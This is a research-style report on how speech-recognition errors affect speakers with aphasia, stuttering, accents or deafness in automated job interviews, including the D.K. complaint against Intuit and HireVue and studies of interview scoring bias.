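Matching recordings on age, gender, race, education, background noise and number of words reduced the gaps to between 1 and 5 points, but they remained statistically significant. These gaps may understate the problem, because matching on the number of words tends to select people with aphasia who can give long answers, who are likely to have milder forms.

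Silence made up 30% of the average recording from a speaker with aphasia, compared with 18% for other speakers. Microsoft's default model stopped transcribing at long silences, and its error rate was 79%. When the team switched to a continuous mode, which keeps transcribing until it is stopped, the rate fell to about the level of the other services. Anyone who deployed the system with its default setting would have lost large parts of these speakers' answers, even if it recognised their words well.

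In *Unheard in the Digital Age*, Amaechi-Okorie and Radeljić (2026) note that voice systems in live use also cut off many people who stutter before they finish a command. This should be easier to fix in one-way interviews, where the applicant can mark the end of an answer by stopping the recording, than in live AI interviews, where the system has to estimate when the applicant has finished.

Whisper also invents text when transcribing these speakers. Mei and colleagues confirmed 56 inventions in its transcripts, 53 of them for speakers with aphasia, and found none in the other five systems. Inventions were more likely in recordings with a larger share of silence, but it is less clear that silence itself causes them. When the team altered 241 recordings in several ways, adding ten seconds of silence at the start did not significantly increase the number of inventions. Adding loud noise throughout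 the recording did, and so did cutting the recording off mid-sentence, after which Whisper tended to supply a word or two that might have come next. If an interview system ends an answer too early, the transcript may therefore end plausibly and not show that the answer was cut off.

Newer versions of Whisper invent less text. In Sridhar and Wu's test, the older version made up text for 14% of stuttered clips and 3.3% of fluent ones, while the newer version did so for 2.9% and 0.9%. For sound repetitions, the rate fell from 22.6% to 6.9%. Some of the remaining inventions are insulting, such as the string of "oink"s that Whisper large-v3 produced when one speaker repeated the first sound of "earth". Others are short additions at the end of a sentence, which a recruiter would be much less likely to notice.

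### What counts as a correct transcript

One speaker in the aphasia audit began "H- h- he he wanted to", broke off after "they were um, ball" and finished with "they were having a ball". A verbatim transcript has 15 words, counting the two fragments and the filler. A cleaned transcript, which gives only the intended message, has eight: "He wanted to, they were having a ball." The error rate depends on which of these the auditor treats as correct:

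| Recogniser's output | Error rate against verbatim transcript | Error rate against cleaned transcript |
|---|---|---|
| All 15 words | 0 / 15 = 0% | 7 / 8 = 88% |
| 12 words, without fragments and filler | 3 / 15 = 20% | 4 / 8 = 50% |
| The eight intended words | 7 / 15 = 47% | 0 / 8 = 0% |

None of the three outputs contains a misheard word. The differences come only from which words the recogniser kept and which the auditor expected. An auditor can reduce the problem by cleaning the machine's output and the human transcript in the same way before comparing them, as Mei and colleagues did.

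Even then, the error rates depend on how much the text is cleaned. For speakers with aphasia, Rev AI had the highest average error rate of the six systems on the original text (78%) but the lowest after the step that removed fillers (20%). Fillers are unlikely to explain the whole drop, because its rate for speakers without aphasia also fell, from 42% to 10%. Differences in formatting, such as punctuation, probably contributed. Once fillers and fragments were gone, removing repeated words and phrases changed each system's average by no more than three percentage points.

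For stuttering, Toyin, Umesh and Aldarmaki found that the choice of reference can change which product looks best. Four of their eleven models show the pattern, with ranks in brackets:

| Model | Against intended words | Against verbatim transcript |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Canary-1B-v2 | 13.9% (1st) | 22.0% (2nd) |
| Whisper large-v3 | 16.1% (2nd) | 25.0% (3rd) |
| NVIDIA Transducer | 23.8% (3rd) | 28.3% (6th) |
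| NVIDIA CTC | 27.4% (5th) | 17.2% (1st) |

Canary and Whisper predict each word partly from the words they have already output, so they tend to drop repetitions and produce ordinary sentences. CTC models rely more on the sound at each moment and keep more of the repetitions. Several NVIDIA models trained on the same data still differed in this way, which suggests that model design matters as well as training data.

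Speakers differ on how much a transcript should clean up their speech. Mei and colleagues surveyed seven people with aphasia, and all six who answered a question about transcript style preferred the most thoroughly cleaned version. Toyin, Apampa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 40 people who stutter and 30 speech-language pathologists in *Aligning Stuttered-Speech Research with End-User Needs*. The people who stutter favoured transcripts of their intended speech for communication, while the pathologists wanted verbatim transcripts for assessment. Sridhar and Wu argue that verbatim transcripts give people who stutter control over how their speech appears, and they regard Whisper's growing tendency to delete repeated words as a step backwards.

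For an interview that rates problem solving, a cleaned transcript is more suitable than a verbatim one, because fragments and repetitions don't reflect the quality of the answer. A verbatim transcript would pass them on to the scoring model and any recruiter who reads it. But a recogniser that cleans up speech may also replace words it couldn't recognise with fluent but wrong ones, so an applicant who disputes a score needs the recording as well as the transcript.

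In a test that measures speaking rate, the choice of transcript can change the score directly. If the example sentence took ten seconds, the rate would be 1.5 words per second from the verbatim transcript and 0.8 from the cleaned one. A vendor's error rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the vendor says which kind of transcript it used as the reference and which kind its scoring model receives.

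### Technical remedies

The easiest remedy is to make the software wait longer when a speaker pauses. Switching to Microsoft's continuous mode recovered speech that came after a pause. Longer waiting does not correct words that the recogniser mishears, however, and a score that counts pauses will still penalise speakers for them.

Training on disfluent speech can reduce transcription errors. *Stuttering-Aware Automatic Speech Recognition for Indonesian Language* (2026) reports that the error rate of a small Whisper model on stuttered Indonesian fell from 81.8% to 12.6% after further training on stuttered speech alone, and to 18.1% when the training also included fluent speech. The starting rate of 81.8% suggests that the model performed poorly on Indonesian or on the recordings themselves, so much of the gain may have come from adapting to those rather than to stuttering. A system that already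 works well has less to gain. Sridhar and Wu cite an experiment in which training on synthetic stuttering lowered the error rate on stuttered utterances by a relative 5.7%, which would reduce a rate of 20% to about 19%.

Suitable recordings are scarce. Mujtaba and Mahapatra (2025) also point out in *Fine-Tuning ASR for Stuttered Speech* that disfluencies vary across speakers and situations, so a model trained on one group of people who stutter may fail with another applicant who stutters. For aphasia, Sanguedolce, Brook and colleagues report in *When whisper listens to aphasia* that training Whisper on recordings of stroke patients significantly lowered its error rate and improved on earlier results for severe cases.

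Other developers leave the recogniser unchanged and correct its transcript afterwards. *STEAMROLLER* (2026) describes a system that uses several AI agents to correct transcripts of stuttered speech. Its English evaluation left out 128 of 245 recordings, which were child-adult dialogues with short or fragmented utterances. A repair system has the least context when answers are fragmented, so its corrections to them are the most likely to be guesses.

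Adapting a recogniser to one person avoids variation between speakers. *Tailored automatic speech recognition in global aphasia with dysarthria* (2026) describes a recogniser built for a single patient with severe aphasia and dysarthria, which affects control of the speech muscles. The recogniser identified the target word in 680 of 936 recordings (73%), while 12 rehabilitation professionals averaged 57% on a smaller sample. Accuracy ranged from 55% to 84% depending on the prompt, such as a picture or the spoken word.

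The listeners heard 13 different target words, but an interview answer can contain any word. Adaptation also requires recordings of the person's speech, which an employer would have to collect before the interview. Applicants would have to do extra work and disclose a disability to get a transcript as accurate as everyone else's.

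## An experiment on whether transcription errors change interview scores

Audits of transcripts show which speakers a recogniser gets wrong most often, but they don't measure how the errors affect scores. Hickman, Langer and colleagues (2024), in *Automated speech recognition bias in personnel selection*, tested whether the errors change the scores of automated job interviews. They used two samples of mock video interviews, one with 1,014 people and one with 414. For each sample they obtained one human transcription and four automatic ones, then trained and tested scoring models on the different transcripts. Because only the transcripts change, this design separates the effect of transcription from differences in what people said.

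The experiment compared people who spoke English as a second language with other speakers, people of colour (and Black people separately) with white people, and men with women. The commercial speech recognisers showed significant bias in nearly all comparisons, though the size of the bias depended on the service. The interview scores nevertheless showed no meaningful measurement bias on either of two tests.

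### The two tests

Both tests treat human ratings of the interview as the correct score and check whether the machine scores depart from them more for one group than for another. The test of differential correlations compares how closely machine scores follow human ratings within each group:

difference = r(A) − r(B)

Here r(A) is the correlation between human and machine scores among members of group A. If transcription errors affect some members of group B badly and others hardly at all, the machine will rank them less accurately and r(B) will fall.

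The test of differential means looks at the gap between the groups' average scores. For each kind of score, the gap is

d = (mean of A − mean of B) / standard deviation,

and the test subtracts the d in the human ratings from the d in the machine scores. If errors take a few points from everyone in group B, the machine's d will be larger.

A system can predict human ratings about equally well for two groups and still widen the gap between their scores, as the mock interviews of Booth and colleagues illustrate. Their model's predictions of how hireable people seemed correlated with human ratings almost equally for women (0.43) and men (0.44). But women's lead over men grew from 0.11 standard deviations in the human ratings to 0.37 in the predictions, a shift large enough for the team to recommend further investigation. The model also used voice and facial features, so transcription may not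 have contributed to the shift. The predictions covered a narrower range than the ratings, which makes any gap look larger when expressed in standard deviations.

### Why errors can wash out

An interview answer usually contains more evidence than a scoring model needs. If an applicant mentions leading a team four times and the recogniser misses one mention, the other three remain. Many errors also affect words that matter little to the score. *Invisible Filters* (2025) checked 30% of its Whisper transcripts of interviews with Indian and British job seekers and found that most errors involved names rather than the substance of the answer. The paper cautions that subtler errors may still have affected the Indian transcripts.

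Differences between people can also be much larger than the effect of the errors. *Accuracy of Speech-to-Text Transcription in a Digital Cognitive Assessment for Older Adults* (Gordon and Wais, 2025) studied an iPad test in which 223 older adults recalled lists of words or named as many animals as they could. The score was the number of correct words that Apple's recogniser picked up, so errors could only lower it. Scores from the automatic transcripts were significantly lower than scores from corrected ones on all six tasks. But the two sets of scores correlated at 0.93 or higher on five tasks and at 0.78 on the sixth, and the differences were too small to matter in practice.

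That test had an advantage over interview software because its recall tasks had expected words, so it could change "swirl" to "squirrel". Everyone in the study was also a fluent English speaker. One small group could consistently lose points even if the correlation across the whole sample is high.

A model trained on automatic transcripts may also learn to rely on words that are usually transcribed correctly. This could have helped in the experiment by Hickman and colleagues, but a vendor that trains its model on clean text and then runs it on automatic transcripts would not get the same benefit.

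*Mitigating Gender and L1 Biases in Automated English Speaking Assessment* (Kwako, 2023), a study of an English speaking test for American schoolchildren, offers some independent support. It also found biases in automatic transcription that did not carry over into speaking scores.

### When errors would not wash out

An invented example shows how a modest difference in transcription can matter. Suppose a model scores an answer by counting relevant terms, and the average answer contains 20 of them in both groups. The software catches 18 for group A and 16 for group B. These losses of 10% and 20% are close to the error rates for white and Black speakers on identical phrases in the 2020 dialect audit. If scores have a standard deviation of 6 terms, the errors put group B behind by

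(18 − 16) / 6 = 0.33 standard deviations.

If scores follow a normal distribution and 30% of group A pass, the pass mark is 0.52 standard deviations above group A's average, at about 21 terms. The same mark is 0.86 standard deviations above group B's average, so about 20% of group B pass. The impact ratio is 0.65, well below four-fifths, although both groups gave equally good answers.

The result depends on how much the errors cost and how selective the employer is:

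| Average loss for group B relative to A | Group A pass rate | Group B pass rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 terms | 30% | 20% | 0.65 |
| Half a term | 30% | 27% | 0.91 |
| 2 terms | 5% | 2.4% | 0.48 |

In the second row, the transcription errors do not carry through to the scores, which could happen if the model recognises the point of an answer without every term. The last row has the same errors as the first, but a stricter pass mark makes them more harmful. If everyone in group B lost exactly two terms, the correlation between human and machine scores would not change, and only the test of means would detect the problem.

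A real system for giving feedback to tutors produced a similar pattern. Ezema, Chandler and colleagues (2025), in *It feels like we’re not meeting the criteria*, studied software that transcribes online maths lessons with Whisper and counts "talk moves", such as asking a student to explain their reasoning. The software identifies these moves with a version of RoBERTa, the public model that HireVue also adapted. The share of tutors' utterances that contained a talk move was:

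| Method | Black tutors | White tutors |
|---|---|---|
| Human coders | 27.1% | 23.3% |
| Software with human transcripts | 25.5% | 22.2% |
| Software with Whisper transcripts | 20.2% | 19.8% |

Switching from human to Whisper transcripts lowered the count by 21% for Black tutors and 11% for white tutors, almost the same losses as in the invented example, and nearly erased Black tutors' lead. That lead is uncertain because each group had only 13 tutors, and it was not statistically significant in the human coding. There is stronger evidence that the software made more mistakes with Black tutors. On Whisper transcripts, the odds of a wrong classification were 1.5 times as high for Black tutors as for white tutors, a significant difference, though the difference was not significant on human transcripts.

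The errors mattered more here than in the interviews, probably because the software analyzed one utterance at a time. An utterance in a lesson may be only a few words long, so a missing word can remove the only sign of a talk move, and every missed move lowers the tutor's total. An interview model rates several long answers together, so it has other words to base its score on when one is missing.

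Ezema and colleagues also tried training the classifier on Whisper transcripts alongside human ones, but this helped little. Its F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, rose from 0.51 to 0.52 for Black tutors and fell from 0.54 to 0.51 for white tutors. Training the recogniser further on equal amounts of speech from Black and white tutors worked better. The classifier's score then rose to 0.58 for Black tutors and stayed at 0.54 for white tutors.

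### What the interview experiment leaves open

None of the comparisons by Hickman and colleagues concerned disability, so their result can't be assumed to hold for deaf applicants or applicants who stutter. Transcription errors have little effect on scores only if enough of the answer is transcribed correctly. That is plausible when a recogniser gets one word in five wrong, but not at the 86% error rate that Zhao and colleagues measured for deaf and hard of hearing speakers with low intelligibility. Comparing transcripts also cannot show whether a scoring system penalises people who stutter for their pauses.

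Race and first language also only roughly predict how someone speaks. Many Black Americans do not use African American English in an interview, and many people with English as a second language have only a slight accent. A group's average score can therefore stay the same while the members with the worst transcripts lose many points. Grouping applicants by the error rate of their own transcripts would show more directly whether those with the worst transcripts lose points.

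Differences in correlation are hard to detect when groups are small. If a sample included 40 Black interviewees and the correlation among them were 0.5, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.2 to 0.7. The test of means is more precise when it compares different transcripts of the same interviews, because each person serves as their own control.

The experiment used mock interviews, and applicants may speak differently when they need the job. It also tested for bias in scores, not for changes in hiring decisions.

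The most serious limitation is that the experiment uses human ratings as the standard. Freie Universität Berlin's *New Meta-Analysis Shows That Having a Dialect or Accent May Disadvantage Applicants* summarises research on hiring bias, and the researchers recommend judging the content of answers rather than the accent. But a model can learn raters' bias against accents even from text. If accented speakers' transcripts often contain a particular kind of error and their human ratings are unfairly low, the model can learn to treat that error as a sign of a weak answer. Its scores would then match the human ratings in every group, and it would pass both tests.

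Models can also amplify a bias in the ratings. Kwako found that BERT, a language model similar to RoBERTa, did so in the school speaking test, although the effect was small.

### Amazon's study of recorded answers

In *Developing and Validating Automated Scoring for an Audio Constructed Response Simulation*, Amazon researchers Liu, McNeney and colleagues invited recently hired professionals and interns to record answers to five workplace scenarios. The automated scores largely reproduced the group differences in human scores, with a somewhat larger gap for some Asian participants. The study is part of a larger article by Koenig, Tonidandel and colleagues (2023), *Improving measurement and prediction in personnel selection*.

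The researchers used answers from 1,709 of the 3,174 participants, those whose answers had been scored by at least five psychologists. They transcribed the recordings with Amazon Transcribe and trained BERT-based models to reproduce the psychologists' average scores on seven skills, including active listening and decision making. On answers held back for the final evaluation, the correlation between human and machine scores ranged from 0.66 to 0.74, depending on the skill.

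The average word error rate was 0.15. It was 0.11 for American-accented English, 0.18 for Indian-accented English and 0.21 for Chinese-accented English. The team had adjusted the recogniser before these rates were measured, so a deployer using the standard product might have seen higher error rates.

The table gives the difference between each group's average score and that of white participants, in standard deviations. A negative number means a lower score.

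| Group | Human scores | Machine scores |
|---|---|---|
| Asian participants | −0.43 | −0.50 |
| Asian participants from non-English-speaking countries | −0.56 | −0.68 |
| Asian participants from English-speaking countries | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| Black participants | +0.09 | +0.04 |
| Hispanic participants | +0.24 | +0.16 |

Women scored higher than men by 0.37 in the human scores and 0.36 in the machine scores.

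Liu and colleagues describe the human and machine differences as similar, which is fair for most groups. But the gap grew by 0.12 for Asian participants who had spent most of their lives in non-English-speaking countries, and did not grow for those from English-speaking countries. A shift of that size would lower a 30% pass rate to about 26%. Transcription errors may have contributed, since the recogniser did worse with Chinese and Indian accents. To find out, the team would have needed to also score human transcripts of the same answers, as Hickman and colleagues did.

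Part of the increase comes from measuring the gap in standard deviations. Between Asian and white participants as a whole, the difference on the original rating scale fell slightly, from 0.20 to 0.18 points, but it grew in standard deviations because the machine's scores varied less than the psychologists'. The standardised gap is more relevant to an employer that ranks applicants, because the same difference in points moves people further down a list when scores are close together.

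One of the scoring system's two models was also trained with a fairness constraint that discouraged predictions correlated with demographic group. This slightly reduced ethnic differences with little loss of accuracy. The results are therefore weaker evidence about systems without such a constraint. The comparison of groups also included answers used to train the models, and machine scores on those answers are likely to follow human scores more closely than they would with new applicants.

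The comparison included only 29 Black participants, too few to support a conclusion about them. The team also tested for predictive bias, which arises when the same score corresponds to different job performance in different groups, and found none. However, the test had only a 14% chance of detecting a small effect for Black participants and a 41% chance for Asian participants. It measured performance by managers' ratings, which may themselves be biased. The ratings also correlated only weakly with the interview scores, at 0.13 for the overall human score and 0.12 for the overall machine score. Statistical corrections for unreliable ratings and for the fact that Amazon had already selected these people raised the correlations to 0.25 and 0.23.

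Everyone in the study had already passed Amazon's tests and interviews, which also limits what the results can show about applicants. The people a speech-based assessment would serve worst may have been missing from the sample.

The psychologists could hear accents in the recordings, although they had been trained to avoid bias. Individual raters agreed only weakly, with reliabilities of 0.21 to 0.29, but their average ratings were much more reliable, at 0.91 to 0.94.

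In the study, between 1.5 and 3% of answers had severe audio problems, which the team found with the help of the recogniser's confidence scores. A live system could use these scores to warn applicants during the assessment and let them record the answer again. But a threshold that flags poor audio might also flag applicants with some accents or speech disabilities, and recording again would not help them.

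### Errors that recruiters see

Transcription errors can also influence human decision-makers, since recruiters may read the transcript of an interview or watch the recording with automatic subtitles. The subtitle experiment in *Lost in Transcription* (2026) measured how much such errors affected the scores of a speaker whom viewers could also hear.

The participants watched one-minute clips from talks by Indian entrepreneurs. Each person saw one clip with accurate subtitles and one with subtitles full of errors, which came from Google Meet. Google Meet's average word error rate on the clips was about 0.31. In one clip, "I left my corporate job" became "I met my pocket job". The researchers used AI voices to give each clip both an Indian and an American accent, so that the speaker's appearance and words stayed the same. Average ratings on a five-point scale were:

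| Rating | Accent | Accurate subtitles | Subtitles with errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker | Indian | 3.98 | 3.48 |
| Speaker | American | 3.88 | 3.43 |
| Content | Indian | 4.21 | 3.87 |
| Content | American | 4.26 | 3.80 |

The errors lowered ratings of the speaker by almost half a point and ratings of the content by about a third of a point. Viewers found the speaker less clear and also less knowledgeable, a judgement that matters in a job interview.

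The penalty was about the same for both accents, but applicants whose accents cause more transcription errors would incur it more often. The experiment was also poorly suited to detecting a difference in penalty between the accents, because listeners in a preliminary test gave the supposedly American voices an average rating of only 27, compared with 18 for the Indian ones, on a scale from 0 (not American) to 100 (American).

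The size of the effect in hiring is uncertain. The participants were online workers rating short talks, and an experienced recruiter who knows that subtitles are unreliable might discount the errors. An earlier study by Kim and colleagues found no effect of subtitle errors on opinions of the speaker, though it controlled less tightly for differences between speakers. The new experiment also compared accurate subtitles only with very poor ones, so it doesn't show how much harm a word error rate of 0.15 would do. The effect might be larger for recruiters who read only a transcript, because the experiment's viewers could check the subtitles against the speaker's voice.

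An employer could therefore find no bias in its machine scores and still disadvantage some applicants by showing recruiters the automatic transcripts used to produce them. It could test for this by giving recruiters human and automatic transcripts of the same answers and comparing the ratings recruiters give each version.

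## The complaint against Intuit and HireVue

Audits can show how often software fails a group of speakers, but a rejected applicant has to show what happened in one interview. D.K., a Deaf Pawnee woman, is trying to do so in a complaint against Intuit, which makes the tax software TurboTax, and HireVue, whose platform Intuit used when she applied for a promotion. Lawyers from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and other organisations filed the complaint on 19 March 2025 with Colorado's Civil Rights Division and the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. They allege disability and race discrimination under state and federal law. Both companies deny this, and HireVue says Intuit did not use its AI scoring.

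Almost everything publicly known about the interview comes from the ACLU's *Complaint of Discrimination* (2025), which presents D.K.'s side. Neither agency has published findings.

### D.K.'s account

D.K. communicates in American Sign Language and in English, which she speaks with a deaf accent. According to the complaint, she worked for Intuit in five tax seasons from late 2019. She began by answering customers' questions and in 2021 became a Tax Expert Lead, helping a team of about 400 tax associates with problems they could not solve. She earned a bonus every year, and her supervisors praised her communication. An early score for how closely she followed call scripts was low, which she blames on software that misrecognised her speech.

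In 2023 she joined Intuit's Accessibility Team. At the end of that tax season, she told the team's chair that HireVue's video interviews might exclude disabled applicants. She says the chair promised to look into it, but she never heard of any action.

Her manager, who was on the hiring team, encouraged her to apply for the next position up, Seasonal Manager. She applied in spring 2024, and on 21 June Intuit invited her to a HireVue interview. The email included an address for technical support but no information about accommodations. D.K. knew from working at the company how to request one, and she asked for CART, live captioning by a trained person. She did not ask for a sign language interpreter because, in her experience, Intuit's interpreters could not handle complex tax concepts. She was also afraid that asking to skip the interview would hurt her chances.

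Intuit replied that HireVue's software had subtitles she could turn on. She says the option wasn't there when she started the interview, so she relied on the automatic captions in Google's Chrome browser. The assessment took about three hours and included about a dozen video questions, mostly on management problems such as an employee who arrives late.

Intuit rejected her on 13 August. On 25 September she received an email with advice on her "application and interview approach". It recommended more concise and direct answers, more flexibility in adapting her communication style to different audiences, and more confidence. It also told her to "practice active listening".

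D.K.'s lawyers describe three ways the interview may have harmed her: she could not fully follow the questions, software probably mis-transcribed her answers, and a scoring model may have added bias. The evidence for the first is much stronger than for the other two.

### Access to the questions

D.K. saw the captions herself, and her emails with Intuit should show what she requested and how the company answered. The accounts differ on how much of the interview lacked subtitles. The complaint says in one passage that there was no option to turn them on and in another that they were missing for portions of the audio. In *I Should Not Have to Fight for Fair Treatment in the Workplace*, D.K. (2025) writes that subtitles "weren't there for all the content" and that Chrome's captions were full of errors.

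This harm does not depend on how anyone scored the answers. An applicant who misunderstands a question may miss its point, and the answer will look weak to a person or a machine even if every word is transcribed correctly. Misunderstanding could also explain the advice about listening, because an applicant in a one-way interview hears only the recorded instructions and questions, which D.K. says she could not fully follow.

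HireVue leaves decisions about accommodations to the employer. Its sample notice to applicants has a button that relaxes the time limits, but extra time would not have supplied the missing words. In the same notice, HireVue tells anyone who needs something else to contact the employer.

### Transcription and scoring

The complaint contains no transcript of D.K.'s answers and no error rate for her speech. Her lawyers infer from general audits of speech recognition that HireVue's transcripts are "likely very inaccurate" for people with accents or speech disabilities. Other accounts of the case go further. Public Justice, one of the organisations representing her, states as fact on its case page, *D.K. v. Intuit/Hirevue*, that the software does not accurately transcribe accents such as hers. Bussing, in *What's Up with AI and HR Tech Litigation?*, writes that the transcripts "were a mess", but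 the complaint does not describe them.

The inference is reasonable but leaves a lot of room for error. The main audit cited for it, by Zhao and colleagues, did not test Rev.ai, the recogniser HireVue uses for AI-scored interviews, and the error rates it found varied widely with how intelligible the deaf speakers were. D.K.'s customers rated her highly when she spoke to them by phone, which suggests people could understand her, but Intuit's own call software reportedly failed to recognise some of her words. That is the only evidence of how any software handled her voice, and it concerns a different product.

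The argument about race is weaker. D.K.'s lawyers cite audits that found more errors for Indigenous speakers of English, among others, and they refer to Indigenous dialects. But they describe her own speech only as having a deaf accent, and do not say that she speaks an Indigenous dialect.

The complaint bases its claim of bias in the scoring model on research into the type of language model that HireVue adapts. One cited study examines bias against 93 stigmatised groups, and another examines prejudice against dialects. This research shows that the starting model can be biased, but HireVue trains it further on interviews and expert ratings. That training could reduce or increase the bias, and only a test of the finished scoring model would show which.

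The feedback email is the only evidence from D.K.'s own application. Its return address and generic wording led her to believe HireVue's automated analysis had produced it. The wording resembles HireVue's definition of its Communication competency, which describes people who "listen attentively" and tailor their message to their audience. But HireVue also gives its rating scales to recruiters who score interviews themselves, so a person could have written similar advice. The email's suggestion that she practise explaining tax concepts must have come from somewhere else, since the general definition doesn't mention tax.

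### The companies' replies

HireVue's chief executive, Jeremy Friedman, told HR Dive that the complaint "is entirely without merit" and rests on a wrong assumption about the technology. "Intuit did not use a HireVue AI-based assessment," he said. Intuit also called the allegations entirely without merit and said it provides reasonable accommodations to all candidates. Neither statement to HR Dive addressed the missing subtitles or explained why Intuit did not provide human captioning.

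If Friedman is right, HireVue's scoring model cannot have lowered D.K.'s score. Some details of her account fit the denial. HireVue's example of an AI-scored assessment has four to six video questions and two or three games, and typically takes 15 to 25 minutes. D.K. describes about twice as many video questions, along with essay and multiple-choice questions, over three hours. HireVue also says that applicants see a consent statement before any AI-scored assessment and can opt out, and the complaint does not mention one. These details are weak evidence, because employers can configure the platform in many ways and HireVue published this description more than a year after the interview.

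The complaint says only that AI "can be used" to transcribe answers on the platform and that the transcripts "may be" scored by AI. It nevertheless alleges that D.K. probably received a lower score because she is Deaf and Indigenous. In the alternative, it alleges that Intuit may have rejected her for those reasons without relying on the software.

Friedman's denial also leaves open whether recruiters saw an automatic transcript. In a product overview, HireVue (2025) says that third-party AI models transcribe its recorded interviews, apparently including those that AI does not score. If that was already true in 2024, a faulty transcript could have influenced a recruiter, much as faulty subtitles lowered viewers' ratings of speakers in the experiment described earlier. A recruiter who only watched the video might also have struggled to understand the applicant's accent.

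### HireVue's published evidence

HireVue's figures cannot show whether its software would have worked for D.K., because none of them covers deaf speakers. The most detailed accuracy figures are in its 2025 Explainability Statement, which the company wrote with the consultancy Best Practice AI and outside lawyers. HireVue compared Rev.ai with other services before adopting it:

| Speakers | Rev.ai word error rate | Other services |
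|---|---|---|
| Applicants in the United States, average | under 10% | 15–25% |
| White, Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants | 7–10% | 15–30% |
| Non-native English speakers | lower than the others, no figure given | no figure given |
| Native American applicants | not reported | not reported |
| Deaf applicants and those with speech disabilities | not reported | not reported |

HireVue does not say how many people it tested or which error rate belongs to which of the four racial groups. If the rate were 7% for white applicants and 10% for Black applicants, both would be low, but the software would make over 40% more errors for Black applicants. The company also analysed errors by country of origin but did not publish the figures for each country. It lists people with "atypical speech" among the candidates its work affects but gives no error rate for them. Independent tests suggest that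 the average doesn't apply to these speakers, since Rev.ai's error rate was 26.3% in the 2024 audit with people who stutter.

HireVue withholds the automated score for a whole interview if the transcript of even one answer is too poor to use. One of its help pages lists "very strong accent" and "unintelligible voice" among the common causes of such transcripts. This safeguard may spare applicants whose speech the recogniser cannot transcribe at all, but those whose faulty transcripts still look usable will receive a machine score.

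*Psychometric Properties of Automated Video Interview Competency Assessments*, by Liff, Mondragon and colleagues, is the main published study of the scoring models. Four of its five authors worked at HireVue, and the fifth was at Utah State University. They built models for 15 competencies from real applicants' interviews, which 30 trained raters had scored. The machine scores correlated at 0.66 on average with the human ratings. When applicants took a second interview on the same competency, about six weeks later on average, the two scores correlated at 0.72.

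Liff and colleagues also compared scores with job performance for 1,124 people in five organisations. The correlations ranged from 0.20 for maintenance workers to 0.27 for call centre workers and averaged 0.24, so the scores accounted for about 6% of the variation in performance. That is modest, but job performance is hard to predict from any interview. An earlier review of structured interviews scored by people found an average correlation of 0.32, or about 10% of the variation.

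Differences between groups were small. In the training sample, they were at most 0.14 standard deviations between men and women, between people under and over 40, and between white applicants and Black, Hispanic or Asian ones. Employers had not supplied demographic data for this sample, so the researchers used software to guess each applicant's group from a still image from the video. In an earlier study, that software had classified race correctly 87% of the time. Wrong guesses mix the groups, which tends to make differences between them look smaller.

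The study has no results by accent, first language or disability, and no Native American group. These omissions also affect the models, because during training HireVue penalises differences in scores only between demographic groups that its developers have labelled. Liff and colleagues labelled sex, age and four racial groups, so the penalty did nothing directly for deaf applicants. HireVue also removed training answers with audio problems or too few words, and re-scored or removed those on which raters disagreed strongly. These steps make the ratings more reliable, but they may also have removed some of the few deaf speakers in the data.

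A bad transcript could also affect several scores at once because of how HireVue built the models. Liff and colleagues first trained the language model to predict ratings of communication, then used it for all 15 competencies. Communication scores correlated at 0.74 on average with the scores for other competencies, more strongly than with human ratings of communication. Transcription errors that make an applicant seem unclear could therefore also lower the scores for problem solving or adaptability. This would need testing, because the correlation may instead reflect able applicants tending to do well on everything.

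HireVue also cites three outside audits it commissioned. One concluded that HireVue's assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". The company's summaries of these audits contain no results for deaf applicants either.

### Current status and missing records

As of December 2026, no decision or settlement is public. Bussing (2026) notes that the public can see little of a case while an agency is handling it, and expects the parties to settle. In October 2026, the ACLU filed a complaint in California against another vendor, Criteria (ACLU, 2026). The complaint is mainly about a test of emotional intelligence, but it also raises concerns about AI video interviews, including that they perform worse for disabled applicants and people with accents.

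The companies should hold, or have held, most of the records that could settle the facts:

| Question | Records needed |
|---|---|
| Did AI score the interview? | Intuit's settings for the interview, any AI consent record, and the report that recruiters saw |
| Could D.K. follow the questions? | The question videos, their subtitle files and the emails about captioning |
| Did software mis-transcribe her answers? | The recording and any automatic transcript |
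| Where did the feedback come from? | The email's template and sending records |
| Why did Intuit reject her? | Recruiters' ratings and notes, any pass mark, and the results of the people it hired |

If AI did score the interview, a test could show whether transcription errors affected the score. Someone who understands D.K.'s speech would transcribe the recording accurately, and HireVue would score both this transcript and the original with the version of the model it used in 2024. The difference between the scores would be the effect of the errors. Comparing both scores with the pass mark or the other candidates' scores would show whether the errors could have changed the decision. The test would not detect bias in the model itself, which would also affect the score from the accurate transcript, or correct for any questions that D.K. misunderstood.

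If people scored the interview, the recruiters' notes would matter most. The notes might show whether reviewers knew D.K. was Deaf, had trouble understanding her, or marked her down for answers that missed the question.

D.K. asked Intuit for her personnel file on 31 October 2024. The complaint says Intuit had shared only minimal documents by the time her lawyers filed it almost five months later. HireVue recommends that employers keep interview data for two years, which for this interview ended in the summer of 2026. If Intuit followed that recommendation, the recording is gone unless one of the companies preserved it for the case.

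## AI interviewers and language models that judge candidates

D.K.'s interview was one-way, so nobody responded to her answers. Newer products hold a live conversation, in which a recogniser transcribes each answer, a language model chooses the next question and a synthetic voice reads it aloud. Language models can also judge the answers, but the largest experiment so far tested software only as an interviewer.

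### A field experiment in the Philippines

*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports an experiment with PSG Global Solutions, a company that recruits customer service staff in the Philippines for large American and European firms. PSG received 70,884 applications between March and June 2025 and randomly assigned the 67,056 eligible ones to three groups. It sent 13,557 to a human recruiter and 40,103 to an AI voice agent, and let the other 13,396 choose between the two.

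Human and AI interviewers followed the same guide, which covered up to 14 topics and allowed follow-up questions. The AI agent told applicants at the start that it was not human. After the interview, applicants took a written English test and a test of analytical skills. A human recruiter then reviewed the recording, transcript and test scores and decided whether to offer a job.

People therefore judged every interview, including those the AI conducted. The experiment shows how well the AI worked as an interviewer, but not whether software would have scored the answers fairly. The table gives the results as a share of all applicants in each group:

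| Outcome | Human interviewer | AI interviewer | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received a job offer | 8.70% | 9.73% | 12% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% | 18% |
| Still employed after one month | 4.62% | 5.42% | 17% |

In absolute terms, AI interviews led to about ten more offers per 1,000 applicants. Only 15% of PSG's recruiters had predicted an increase.

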